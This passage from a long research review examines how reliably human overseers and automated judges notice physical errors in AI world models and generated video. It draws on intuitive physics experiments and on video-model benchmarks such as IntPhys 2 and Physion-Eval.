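
If people react to an agent's rollouts in the same way, their objections indicate that something is wrong more reliably than they identify which rule is wrong. A developer who examined only the frame where reviewers objected could correct the wrong transition.

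### ADEPT, a model of physical surprise

To find out what kind of reasoning could produce such reactions, the same group had built a computer model called ADEPT. Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, describe how it processes a video:

1. **Object extraction.** Neural networks find the objects in each frame and estimate their rough shape, size, position, velocity and rotation. ADEPT represents screens as thin boxes and everything else as ellipsoids. It loses detail this way, but it can handle objects unlike any in its training data.
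2. **Physical prediction.** ADEPT keeps many guesses about the scene, called *particles*. Each particle is a complete list of objects and their states, including objects that are out of sight. A physics engine with some randomness moves every particle forward to the next frame. Very rarely, it also adds or removes an object or gives one a new velocity, so that ADEPT can recover after something impossible happens.
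3. **Particle filtering.** ADEPT compares each particle with the new frame. Particles whose predicted outlines overlap well with the observed ones gain weight. ADEPT then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.
4. **Surprise.** ADEPT computes how improbable the new frame was, given everything before it.

If wₘ is the weight of particle m, the surprise at each frame is approximately

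−log Σ wₘ × P(new frame | particle m)

Suppose a cube goes behind a screen and the screen then drops. Nearly all the particles still include the cube. If the cube is there and the frame had a probability of 0.9, the surprise is about 0.15 bits. If the cube is gone, only the few particles that happened to lose it fit the frame. If that makes the frame's probability 1 in 1,000, the surprise is about 10 bits. A video's score is its highest surprise at any moment.

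The training videos contained only ordinary motion. Smith and colleagues found that on 1,512 test videos, ADEPT scored the violation higher than the control in 79% of pairs. Three neural networks that made predictions without representing separate objects did so in 47% to 63% of pairs. Only ADEPT did better than chance in all eight scenarios, and in six of them its accuracy was close to that of the adults' ratings.

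Block was one of the two exceptions. ADEPT measures the distance between an object's predicted and observed positions, ignoring anything between them. When an object turned up just past the wall, ADEPT sometimes attributed the small distance to perception error. An automated judge built this way could miss an agent's belief that it can walk through thin walls.

In the 2020 study, Smith and colleagues also tested whether ADEPT could predict when people would press the key. They assumed people react when surprise passes a threshold, and allowed about a second for the response. The predicted timing was roughly right in many scenarios, but ADEPT missed some of people's surprises in Vanish and reacted too early in the long Overturn scenario. The researchers also chose the threshold and the delay to fit the data, so the match is only moderate evidence that people reason as ADEPT does. They couldn't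 get any usable predictions from the networks without objects.

Other researchers have since used violation of expectation to test AI video models. For example, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) measures surprise in the part of the scene where the violation occurs.

### Some impossible events seem more impossible than others

The weak reaction to Delay fits a wider pattern. McCoy and Ullman asked 201 American adults to imagine a world with wizards and rank ten spells by the effort they would take. Conjuring a frog into existence ranked hardest overall, and 53% of the participants included in the analysis ranked it hardest. Making a frog cease to exist was also near the top, followed by turning it into a mouse or splitting it in two. Teleporting it a foot forward, levitating it and changing its colour ranked easiest.

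McCoy and Ullman repeated the experiment twice with new participants, who gave each spell points, and found almost the same order. Participants gave conjuring a frog about four times as many points as levitating one. People who had seen or read a lot of fantasy gave much the same order as people who hadn't, which counts against the idea that they learned the order from fiction. McCoy and Ullman point out that the hardest spells break the principles that infants seem to acquire earliest, while the easiest ones change only incidental properties such as location and colour.

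The order helps explain the answers in the Discontinuous scenario. One object teleporting is less drastic than one of two objects ceasing to exist, so people may prefer that explanation when they look back.

People also distinguish between violations of the same principle. Shtulman and Morgan (2017), in *The explanatory structure of unexplainable events*, gave students pairs of spells and asked which would be harder to learn. Most said levitating a bowling ball would be harder than levitating a basketball, although weight shouldn't matter once magic has removed the need for support. Across six such pairs about physical objects, 85% of the students' choices matched the researchers' predictions. When another group could also answer "equally difficult", 57% of choices matched the predictions, still well above the 33% expected by chance.

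Gong and Shtulman (2021), in *The Plausible Impossible*, found the same tendency among Chinese students, who chose the predicted physical spell 79% of the time when they had to pick one. But the effect disappeared when each person saw only one spell from each pair and rated its difficulty. The physical spells that should have been harder averaged 2.8 on a seven-point scale and the easier ones averaged 3.2, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People may therefore find differences in degree hard to judge without a comparison. McCoy and Ullman did find differences between groups who saw different versions of a spell, such as levitating a frog by 1 foot or by 100 feet, but it may have helped that they had told everyone that changing a frog's colour takes ten points, which gave the groups a shared reference.

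In both the rankings and the video ratings, creating or destroying an object is a more serious violation than moving it. However, ratings of effort aren't the same as ratings of surprise, and nobody in these studies was looking for errors.

### Noticing without being asked, and explaining it away

People may react to these violations even when they aren't looking for them. Balaban, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory*, recorded electrical brain activity while adults watched objects pass behind a screen. When an object appeared or vanished behind the screen, this disrupted a signal associated with tracking objects, even though the participants only had to remember what the objects looked like.

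The researchers then ran the experiment with 16 new participants and added a hole in the floor behind the screen. Objects emerged or failed to emerge just as before, but the hole now offered a possible explanation. Tracking was no longer disrupted, and there was evidence that people kept vanished objects in mind, as though the objects had fallen down the hole. *Goldilocks pattern of learning after observing unexpected physical events* (Cao, Liu and Feigenson, 2025) describes a similar effect in infants, who explore a ball that seems to have passed through a wall but stop doing so once they have seen a hole in the wall.

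Brain imaging of adults also suggests that these reactions are more than a response to unusual images. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults while they watched scenes based on infant experiments. Early visual areas didn't respond differently to expected and unexpected events. Areas involved in directing attention responded more to unexpected events of every kind, whether an object passed through a wall or a character behaved inefficiently. One area involved in physical prediction, the left supramarginal gyrus, responded more to unexpected physical events in particular. These results can't settle the argument about looking times, since infants' brains may work differently.

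A more surprising event can be harder to explain. Cao and colleagues showed 243 students a video of an object rolling down a ramp towards a wall, with a screen hiding what happened. Removing the screen revealed up to three violations at once: the object could have passed the wall, changed colour, turned into something else or started floating. Each added violation increased the students' surprise. The researchers also scored how plausibly the students' explanations accounted for the event, and these scores were highest with one violation and fell with two and three. An agent with several false beliefs might therefore alarm a reviewer more but be harder to diagnose.

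### Which false beliefs would stand out?

An overseer should most easily notice false beliefs in which something starts or stops existing, such as the vanishing fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of Doom. Objects that pass through walls or hang in the air should also attract attention, if the overseer can see the wall or see that nothing is holding the object up.

People are more likely to miss errors of amount. DINO-WM's halved distances break none of the four principles, and its rollouts would show an agent moving smoothly through a room. Delay suggests that people react only weakly even to an extreme error of speed. Showing the predicted movement beside a real one would let the overseer compare the two.

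The delivery robot's belief about the tile is also an error of amount. Robots do slip sometimes, so a rollout with one slip looks normal. Even at the true slip probability of 0.2, the robot would slip in one crossing out of five. Five slips in five rollouts would be stronger evidence of the error, since this has a probability of about 33% if the robot slips 80% of the time and 0.03% if it slips 20% of the time. An overseer is much more likely to object if a tester shows them the stated probability, or many rollouts together, than if they see a single video.

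The overseer might notice the robot's detour first. Liu and colleagues note that adults are surprised when a person takes a long route although a shortcut is available. But a wet tile would explain the detour as well as the hole explained the missing objects, and an overseer who thought of that explanation might not investigate further.

People can be strongly surprised by a belief that is true in the agent's environment. For example, a rock on Cloos and colleagues' island produces blocks, which breaks permanence, so an agent's correct belief about the rock would cause a false alarm. People can also be wrong about ordinary physics, especially about how things move, and they would have no reason to object to an agent that shares their mistake.

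## Where do people's own intuitions about physics mislead them?

Suppose the delivery robot has to drop a parcel into a chute in the floor as it rolls past at 1 metre per second. It lets go from a height of 1 metre. The parcel takes about 0.45 seconds to fall and keeps moving forward at the robot's speed, so the robot has to let go about 45 cm before the chute. A robot that expects the parcel to fall straight down will let go directly above the chute and miss.

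Many overseers would make the same mistake. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews experiments on this *straight-down belief*. About half of people predicted that a ball released by a moving carrier would fall vertically. When people tried to drop a ball onto a target on the floor while walking in a straight line, about half let go directly above the target. About half also reported a vertical fall when they watched videos and animations in which the object followed a curve.

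A common-sense check fails in two ways when overseers hold such a belief. They accept one robot's false belief that the parcel will fall straight down, because they share it. They object to another robot's true belief that the parcel will land 45 cm further on, because it looks wrong to them. If a share q of overseers hold the false belief, and each objects to exactly those predictions that contradict their own, the hit rate is 1 − q and the false alarm rate is q. Youden's J is therefore

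J = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Hardly anyone thinks a box stops existing when something hides it, so for that belief q is close to 0 and J is close to 1. For the parcel, q is about a half and J is about 0, so the check is useless. If more than half of overseers are wrong, J is negative, and a developer would do better to assume the opposite of what they say.

### Curved tubes, pendulums and thrown balls

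McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. Over half showed serious misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses. In the best-known problem, a ball rolls through a curved tube that lies flat on a table. Once the ball leaves the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it rolls in a straight line, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Across several early studies, about 36% of the paths people drew were curved, rising to 49% among people who had never studied physics. People do better when the tube is a garden hose with water coming out of it, although the physics is the same.

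People do even worse with pendulums. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave 32 students four diagrams of a ball swinging on a cord and asked where it would go if someone cut the cord at that moment. At the end of a swing the ball is briefly still, so it falls straight down. Anywhere else it is moving, so it follows a curve starting in the direction of its motion. Only 22% of the students drew roughly correct paths, and only 6% got all four right. The others made various mistakes, such as drawing the ball always falling straight down or flying outwards along the line of the cord.

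The third classic error is the belief that a thrown ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand. Gravity slows a ball while it rises and speeds it up while it falls, and air resistance slows it throughout. Nothing speeds it up just after release. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, showed 176 students a drawing of one person throwing a ball to another and asked how its speed would change on the way. Of these students, 47% thought it would speed up after release, either for a while or all the way to the catcher. In a second group of 48, mostly sports students, 40% gave one of these answers, and experience with ball games made no detectable difference. In a third group of 84, 54% thought the ball would speed up and then slow down, and another 7% thought it would speed up all the way.

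Hecht and Bertamini point out that this belief isn't just a rough version of real physics. Even the medieval theory of impetus, which held that a thrower puts a push into the ball, had the push fading after release. They suggest that people attribute the thrower's intentions to the ball, or feel that the thrower still has some power over it while it is close.

Vicovaro proposes a broader explanation, that people generalise too far from their experience of pushing and holding things. For example, a steel ball presses harder on the hand than a polystyrene one, so people expect it to fall much faster. But they would fall together in a vacuum, and air resistance usually makes only a small difference. If an agent's world model made heavy parcels fall much faster than light ones, many overseers would see nothing wrong.

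### Wrong motion that looks natural

An overseer wouldn't normally draw anything. They would watch a rollout and decide whether it looked wrong, which might be easier.

Hecht and Bertamini also tested this, first asking 96 students to rate twelve drawings of a ball's path from 1 (impossible) to 10 (very natural). Students gave high ratings to parabolas, which are correct if air resistance is ignored, but also to sine curves and arcs of circles. They were even somewhat tolerant of a path from a 1577 artillery manual, in which the ball goes up in a straight line, turns through an arc and drops vertically. Only paths made entirely of straight lines looked clearly wrong to them.

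The researchers then animated throws with a parabolic path but an altered horizontal speed. When the ball left the hand at a shallow angle of 10°, the eleven viewers found a throw that wrongly sped up after release more natural than one with the correct constant horizontal speed. At 45°, they preferred the correct motion. The researchers also asked them to mark the part of the path that looked strange, but the marks formed no obvious clusters, and many viewers were uncomfortable with the task.

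Viewers judged the motion more accurately in a more realistic three-dimensional version. On average, nine new viewers rated the correct motion highest, although two still preferred balls that sped up after release. This version also used a different launch angle, so realism may not explain all of the improvement.

Viewers have also preferred other wrong motions to correct ones on screen. Vicovaro describes a study of a ball rolling down a curved ramp. If friction is negligible, the ball's speed depends only on how far it has descended, but most viewers found the motion more natural when speed depended on the ramp's steepness at that point. An overseer with this preference would pass an agent that made the same mistake and question one that had the physics right.

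People can also judge the same error differently depending on what seems to have caused the motion. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues (2014) recorded a real person throwing a tennis ball and changed the ball's speed at release. Viewers accepted large increases in speed but were less tolerant of decreases, especially for underarm throws. When the researchers replaced the thrower with a ramp that released the ball in the same way, viewers accepted decreases more readily than increases.

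### Balls and jumping people

People seem to judge the motion of human bodies more strictly than that of balls. NTT's *Escape from the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reports that a bouncing ball looks natural to most people even when gravity is about 60% of normal, which makes a fall take 29% longer. Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024) found in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others’ jumping motion* that people preferred normal gravity for human jumps.

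They took recordings of jumps, displayed each jumper as a set of moving dots, and changed the height and duration of the jump separately. If g is the strength of gravity and T is the time in the air, the height of a jump is

height = gT² / 8

A jump twice as high should therefore last about 1.4 times as long. The 32 participants rated 81 combinations of height and duration. Jumps that fitted the formula tended to look natural even when they were much higher or lower than the original. NTT's announcement of the study, *Discovery of Differences in the Brain's Perception of "Naturalness" in Human Jumping* (2025), gives a correlation of −0.89 between the ratings and a model's measure of how far each jump departed from normal gravity. The correlation was strongest when the model's value for gravity was almost exactly the Earth's.

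Participants found a jump less natural when gravity was too strong than when it was too weak. Doubling a jump's height and halving its duration implies gravity eight times its normal strength, while halving the height and doubling the duration implies gravity one-eighth of its normal strength. In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to human jumps and found that viewers detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration.

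The findings about balls and jumpers come from separate experiments, so differences in method could explain some of the contrast. In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) made a more direct comparison by giving three types of character the same motions. Viewers were more sensitive to some errors on the more human-like characters. How a developer draws the agent in a rollout could therefore affect which errors people catch.

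Correct motion can also look wrong when objects bounce. Yokosaka and colleagues cite earlier work in which dots bouncing under normal gravity seemed to move by themselves, while dots bouncing under weaker gravity looked like ordinary bouncing objects. An overseer might therefore object to an agent's correct prediction of a bounce.

*Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality* gives figures that allow a rough estimate of J for gravity errors. Sixteen people watched a ball roll down a slope and fall off the end, tried to intercept it, and then said whether its motion had looked natural. They typically called it natural 83% of the time when gravity was correct throughout, and 67%, 58%, 42% and 27% of the time in four conditions with incorrect gravity. If "unnatural" counts as a flag, the false alarm rate is about 17% and the hit rates range from 33% to 73%. J is then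 between about 0.17 and 0.57, so people detected the errors, but far from reliably.

### Does realistic motion correct the errors?

Some psychologists argue that the classic errors come mostly from testing people with drawings. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out the correct path of a ball leaving a curved tube when they saw the ball moving.

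Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, report the same result for the pendulum. People who draw the wrong path for the ball tend to reject that path when they see it animated. In a still picture of the ball at the end of its swing, people can easily forget that the ball has stopped. An animation shows the swing and the fall separately, and people know that a stationary object falls straight down when released.

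Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, conclude that animation produces accurate judgments only when a single dimension of information matters. Viewers only have to follow the position of a falling ball's centre, but for a spinning object they also have to consider how its mass is distributed.

Proffitt and Kaiser describe a test with an animated satellite made of hinged solar panels. When the panels open, the satellite should spin more slowly, like a skater stretching out their arms. Viewers objected if it stopped or reversed, but every other outcome looked equally natural, including speeding up. People have the same difficulty without animation. Students answered questions about floating objects almost perfectly when only one property mattered, but they did no better than chance when asked what happens to the water level in a tank if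 someone moves a heavy bolt from a toy boat into the water. Most said the level would stay the same. It falls, because the bolt displaces its weight in water while it is in the boat but only its volume once it sinks.

Experts can share these mistaken intuitions. Proffitt and Kaiser report that twenty high-school physics teachers had much the same intuitions about wheels as students did, although the teachers could work out the answers with time and paper. In *Understanding wheel dynamics*, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990) found similar misunderstandings among bicycle racers. A developer who hires physicists as overseers should give them time to calculate, because their first impressions may be no better than anyone else's.

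### Acting instead of drawing

The students who drew poor pendulum paths had already done two tasks with the same pendulum on a computer. In one, they moved a bucket to catch the ball after the cord was cut. In the other, they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. The ball's fall was hidden. For 75% of the students, a model that used correct physics with some added uncertainty explained their choices better than models based on the common mistakes.

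In a second experiment, Smith, Battaglia and Vul showed some students the moving pendulum before they drew the path. This changed the students' estimates of the ball's speed, but the researchers found no evidence that the students used more accurate physics. The kind of response, rather than the moving display, seems to have improved performance. Two other works are consistent with this. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were more accurate about the curved tube when they had to catch a real ball coming out of it. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* notes that people are good at intercepting balls that roll down slopes but poor at spotting incorrect motion in animations of them.

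A tester could use this by having people act in a simulator, for instance by trying to drop the parcel into the chute themselves, and comparing their choices with the agent's expectations. But this might not work, since about half of the people who dropped a real ball while walking missed their target. Vicovaro also reports that people make larger errors in predicting where they will first see their reflection when they stand near a real mirror than when they answer on paper.

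### Knots

Croom and Firestone (2024), in *Tangled Physics*, looked for an everyday subject that people would misjudge even with realistic displays, and chose knots. They used four simple knots that join two pieces of string. The reef knot is the strongest and the grief knot the weakest, although they look similar. In each trial, participants saw two knots and chose the one they thought would be harder to pull apart.

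Guessing would give 50% correct. Applying J = 1 − 2q to the share of wrong choices shows how these people would do as checkers of an agent's beliefs about which knot is stronger:

| What participants saw | Correct choices | J |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 42.1% | −0.16 |
| Computer renderings | 44.8% | −0.10 |
| Videos they could rotate | 49.6% | −0.01 |
| Photographs with diagrams | 36.9% | −0.26 |

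The videos raised people's accuracy only to chance, and the diagrams didn't help. People could see the structure of the knots, since another group matched each photograph to one of four diagrams correctly 92.5% of the time. But they couldn't work out from the structure how the knot would behave.

Their errors were also consistent. In the photograph experiment, participants chose the grief knot in 67% of the comparisons that included it and the reef knot in 34%. Asking more people doesn't correct an error that most of them share. If three overseers each independently had a 36.9% chance of being right, a majority vote would be right only 31% of the time. Similarly, developers who look for errors by checking where models disagree will miss the errors that models share because they were trained on the same faulty data.

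Croom and Firestone argue that unfamiliarity with knots doesn't explain the result, since an ordinary shoelace knot contains a reef knot, and people reason well about gears and pulleys, which most of them handle less often. The result seems compatible with the limit that Kaiser and colleagues found, because a knot's strength depends on how several strands press on and twist around each other. An overseer doing a common-sense check can likewise understand exactly what a rollout shows and still be wrong about whether it could happen.

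### Feeling that one understands

Overseers often don't know which of their intuitions are weak, so they can't compensate for them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then had the participants write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and fell further after participants answered a question that tested the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

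The illusion was weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as countries' capitals, procedures and the plots of films. People can easily check whether they can name a capital, but they rarely try to explain fully how a lock works. Rozenblit and Keil also suggest that seeing a device's parts makes people feel they know how it works. A clear video of a rollout could have the same effect on an overseer.

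A tester could reduce the problem by stopping the rollout before the important event and asking the overseer to write down what will happen next and why. Someone who can't explain why is a poor judge of that prediction, however confident they felt beforehand. This wouldn't catch people who can fluently explain a false belief, such as the straight-down belief.

### Looking elsewhere

People can miss even a violation that contradicts everyone's intuitions if they are attending to something else, an effect known as *inattentional blindness*. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris had people watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the players. Across all versions of the video, 46% of the 192 viewers didn't notice the gorilla or the woman.

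Experts can miss things in their own field too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small lumps in lung scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average lump. Twenty (83%) didn't report seeing the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of these 20 had looked directly at it.

These results limit what we can conclude from the experiments on vanishing objects. Participants watched short scenes with few objects, and the researchers had usually told them to look for something surprising. Even in Balaban and colleagues' study, where people weren't looking for violations, the objects that vanished were ones they had to remember. An overseer checking whether a robot reaches its destination could miss a box that disappears at the side of the corridor. A second overseer with the same instructions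 may not help much, because both will be watching the robot. It would probably be better for one to watch the robot and the other to watch the boxes.

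## How well do people and AI judges catch physical errors in video models?

A video generation model takes a starting image, a written description or both, and produces a short clip of what happens next. It is a learned world model because it has to predict how a scene will change, although most video models respond to text instead of an agent's actions. Anyone can watch the clips, so they are a convenient way to test whether people notice physical errors. The errors come from training, so testers don't have to plant artificial ones that may not resemble real ones. In one respect the test is easier than checking an agent's plans, because no planner has selected the clips that look most successful.

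Testers can show a video model physically impossible events and measure its surprise, as psychologists do with infants. They can also have the model generate clips and ask people or AI judges to look for physical errors.

### Showing a model impossible events

Prediction error usually serves as the measure of a video model's surprise. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, compresses short stretches of video into lists of numbers. A tester gives the model the first part of a clip, has it predict the numbers for the rest, and measures how far they are from the numbers for the frames that really follow. Some scenes are harder to predict than others whatever happens in them, so testers compare two videos that differ only in the impossible event:

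surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

A positive score counts as a correct answer, and guessing would be right half the time.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 1,416 computer-generated videos with realistic lighting and backgrounds. The test covers permanence, continuity, solidity and *immutability*, the principle that objects keep their shape and structure. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either goes straight on or changes course. Going straight on is possible only without the brick, and changing course only with it, so a model can't do well just by treating one kind of motion as odd.

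The researchers also tested *vision-language models*, AI systems that take in images or video and answer questions about them. These judged one video at a time, as did the human annotators. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with scores on the original IntPhys test, which used much simpler scenes:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
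| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (4B) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | not tested | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA was nearly perfect on the simple scenes but close to chance on the realistic ones. A developer who had tested it only on the simple scenes would have concluded that it had learned these principles. The models' scores on the main set are also slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

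The human figures are majority votes among three annotators. If the annotators made mistakes independently, a single annotator would have been right about 89% of the time on the main set, for a Youden's J of about 0.77. That is still very good, but the researchers had told the annotators that some videos might contain errors, and every error broke a principle that adults readily notice.

More training video doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris et al., 2025) tested four models on IntPhys 2, and all scored between 50% and 54%. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. A version of V-JEPA trained only on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on three young children's heads scored 50%. The best of the four was trained on just 128 hours of online tutorials.

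Surprise works better as a test when the environment is simple and familiar to the model. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained small world models for planning in three simulated environments, one of them a robot arm moving a cube. When they teleported an object partway through a recording, the model's surprise rose sharply in all three. When they abruptly changed an object's colour, surprise rose less, and not by a statistically significant amount. This weaker response to colour changes might not matter for a robot that only pushes blocks, but it would matter where colour marks a hazard.

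A lack of surprise is also hard to interpret. A model that predicts vanishing and persisting balls equally well may expect balls to vanish or have no definite expectation either way.

### When the surprise is in the wrong place

Chance differences in the background can also decide whether a model's answer counts as correct, because the usual score averages prediction error over the whole frame, which a typical V-JEPA model divides into 196 patches. Suppose a ball vanishes, and this raises the error by 0.07 in each of the four patches where the ball should be. The average rises by only about 0.0014. If the other 192 patches are each easier to predict in the impossible video by 0.002, the impossible video has the lower average error, which counts as a wrong answer even though the model reacted to the missing ball. Background differences can also produce a correct answer from a model that didn't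 react to it.

Bordes and colleagues recorded some of their scenes several times, with only details such as drifting clouds differing between recordings, so that testers could measure the effect of those details. Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame and found very similar curves for possible and impossible videos, which makes the averages highly sensitive to noise.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* compares the overall score with a local one, which uses only the patches where the objects in the two videos differ, from the moment they first differ. For a V-JEPA model partway through training, the results on 150 pairs of videos were:

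| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Overall score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The local and overall scores disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). In one pair, the local score was clearly positive (0.069) but the overall score was negative (−0.017). In another, the overall score was barely positive (0.0007) but the local score was negative (−0.032), meaning that the impossible event was easier for the model to predict in the place where it happened.

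The 28.7% figure shouldn't be taken as typical. This model did no better than guessing by either score, and disagreement rose from about 11% before training to about 41% during it, then fell back to about 11%. Comparing finished models is more informative. The model trained on children's head-camera video was right about continuity in roughly 80% of pairs by the overall score but only 54% by the local one, so most of its apparent understanding came from something other than the violation. A larger V-JEPA model did slightly better by the local score (73%) than by the overall one (68%).

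Even local surprise measures how hard an event is to predict, not whether it is physically possible. If an object vanishes, the model no longer has to predict its movement, so the prediction error can fall. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* reports examples in which the error at the violation was lower in the impossible video than in the possible one. It suggests the missing movement may be why, but didn't test this.

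Local scoring requires someone to mark where the violation is, so it is useful for testing whether a model has learned a known principle, but it can't find errors that nobody has thought of. The comparison also needs a physically possible version of the same video, which a tester won't have for most events that an agent encounters in use.

### What viewers notice in generated video

People can look for physical errors in the videos a model generates without listing possible violations in advance. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave five video models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, the first frame and a caption from each of 2,486 real videos and had them generate what came next. Some of the real videos showed physical processes from a third-person view, and others were first-person recordings of people working in kitchens.

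Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees searched the generated clips for physical errors, using slow motion when needed. Two annotators checked each clip independently, and a more experienced one settled disagreements. The annotators found at least one error in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Abrupt changes in an object's texture or fine detail were common in both. The other common error was materials behaving wrongly in third-person clips, and objects appearing, vanishing or changing identity in first-person clips.

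Zhang and colleagues selected clips with clear errors and mixed them with an equal number of real ones. Sixteen untrained viewers watched the silent clips, each 4 to 8 seconds long, and said whether the events looked physically realistic. They made over 12,000 judgements. Their J ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 on third-person clips, depending on which model had made them, and from 0.48 to 0.62 on first-person clips.

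J can't exceed the hit rate, so viewers missed at most 63% to 75% of the faulty third-person clips and at most 38% to 52% of the faulty first-person ones. The true figures depend on how often they wrongly rejected real clips. If they did so 10% of the time, they missed 53% to 65% of the faulty third-person clips and 28% to 42% of the first-person ones. Many clips contained more than one error, so viewers who rejected a clip could still have missed some of its errors.

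This is far worse than the annotators' performance on IntPhys 2, for several likely reasons. The researchers told viewers to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch, and they counted each answer separately instead of taking a majority vote. Many of the errors were also less basic than a ball passing through a brick. Viewers may have done better on the first-person clips partly because objects often vanish or appear in them, which adults find especially surprising. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that video models make worse errors in these clips because they have seen less first-person video in training and have trouble with the moving camera.

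The results may still overstate how well viewers detect physical errors. All the clips with physical errors were generated, and the rest were real, so viewers who rejected a clip because it looked artificial were also counted as detecting an error. Adding generated clips without physical errors would have shown how often this happened.

In third-person clips, viewers did best with the movement of rigid objects and with soft solids changing shape, and worse with light and heat. In first-person clips, they did best with cutting, breaking and mixing, and worse with flowing liquids, heat and friction. J was also higher when the action was fast. The video models may have made worse mistakes on some subjects, so these differences don't necessarily reflect the viewers' abilities. Even so, the weak result for friction is a bad sign for checks on beliefs like the delivery robot's.

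Errors are so common in these clips that missed errors are a bigger problem than false alarms, the reverse of the usual base-rate problem. Suppose a viewer has a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and 83 of 100 clips contain an error. The viewer flags about 33 faulty clips and 2 good ones, so nearly every flag is right. But about 50 of the 65 clips the viewer accepts are also faulty. When a world model makes this many mistakes, an overseer's objection is good evidence of an error, but their approval is only weak evidence that there is none.

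### Where viewers look

People probably miss some errors because they aren't paying attention to them. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them real and half generated by Veo 3.1. Participants described each of the first 20 clips in a sentence, then said whether each of another 20 was AI-generated.

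When participants knew that a clip might be AI-generated, their eyes made longer jumps on generated clips and rested for less time in each place. In one clip, a balloon burst while a stick on the apparatus next to it turned into two. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while people looking for signs of AI spent more time on the sticks. The detection task always came second, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference.

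People could miss errors even when they were looking for them. In another clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turned from green to brown. Participants who judged the clip real had looked more at other parts of the scene than at the tennis ball. Overall, participants were right 66.4% of the time, which corresponds to a J of about 0.33 because half of the clips were real. They did better on clips of physics experiments (70.8%) than on professional footage of subjects such as wildlife and food (62.0%).

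Participants judged whether a clip was AI-generated, which isn't quite the same as judging its physics. Fifteen of the 40 said they relied on a general impression, such as that everything looked too perfect, and the other 25 said they looked for specific anomalies.

These recordings offer little evidence that viewers' eyes react to errors they don't consciously notice, as infants' looking times are supposed to do. Gaze hardly differed between real and generated clips. Pupils were larger for generated clips in the detection task, but the researchers hadn't controlled the clips' brightness, which also affects pupil size. Gaze did vary with what viewers believed. They looked at more places in a generated clip when they ended up judging it real, perhaps because they kept searching for an anomaly without finding one.

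For an overseer, this suggests asking explicitly for errors and replaying the clip, watching a different object each time. Shi and colleagues didn't test replaying, but the expert annotators in *Physion-Eval* could replay clips slowly and often described several separate errors in one clip.

### Are people's ratings a good measure?

Researchers also score automated checks against people's judgements, so it matters whether those judgements are reliable. *PHYPROBE* (2026) argues that they are too coarse and unstable to serve as a precise measure. Citing earlier research, it says that viewers reliably notice only obvious violations, and that their ratings drift as video models improve. A clip that seemed fairly realistic to raters a few years ago might get a low mark from people used to better videos. Physical errors also tend to occur alongside visual flaws such as blurring, so a low rating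 for physics may instead reflect poor picture quality.

Raters can still agree closely with one another. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 195 generated clips from 1 to 5 on whether they showed the right objects, the right actions and plausible physics, and on overall quality. For a subset of the clips, the intraclass correlation was 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and a value near 0 means the differences between ratings have little to do with the clips.

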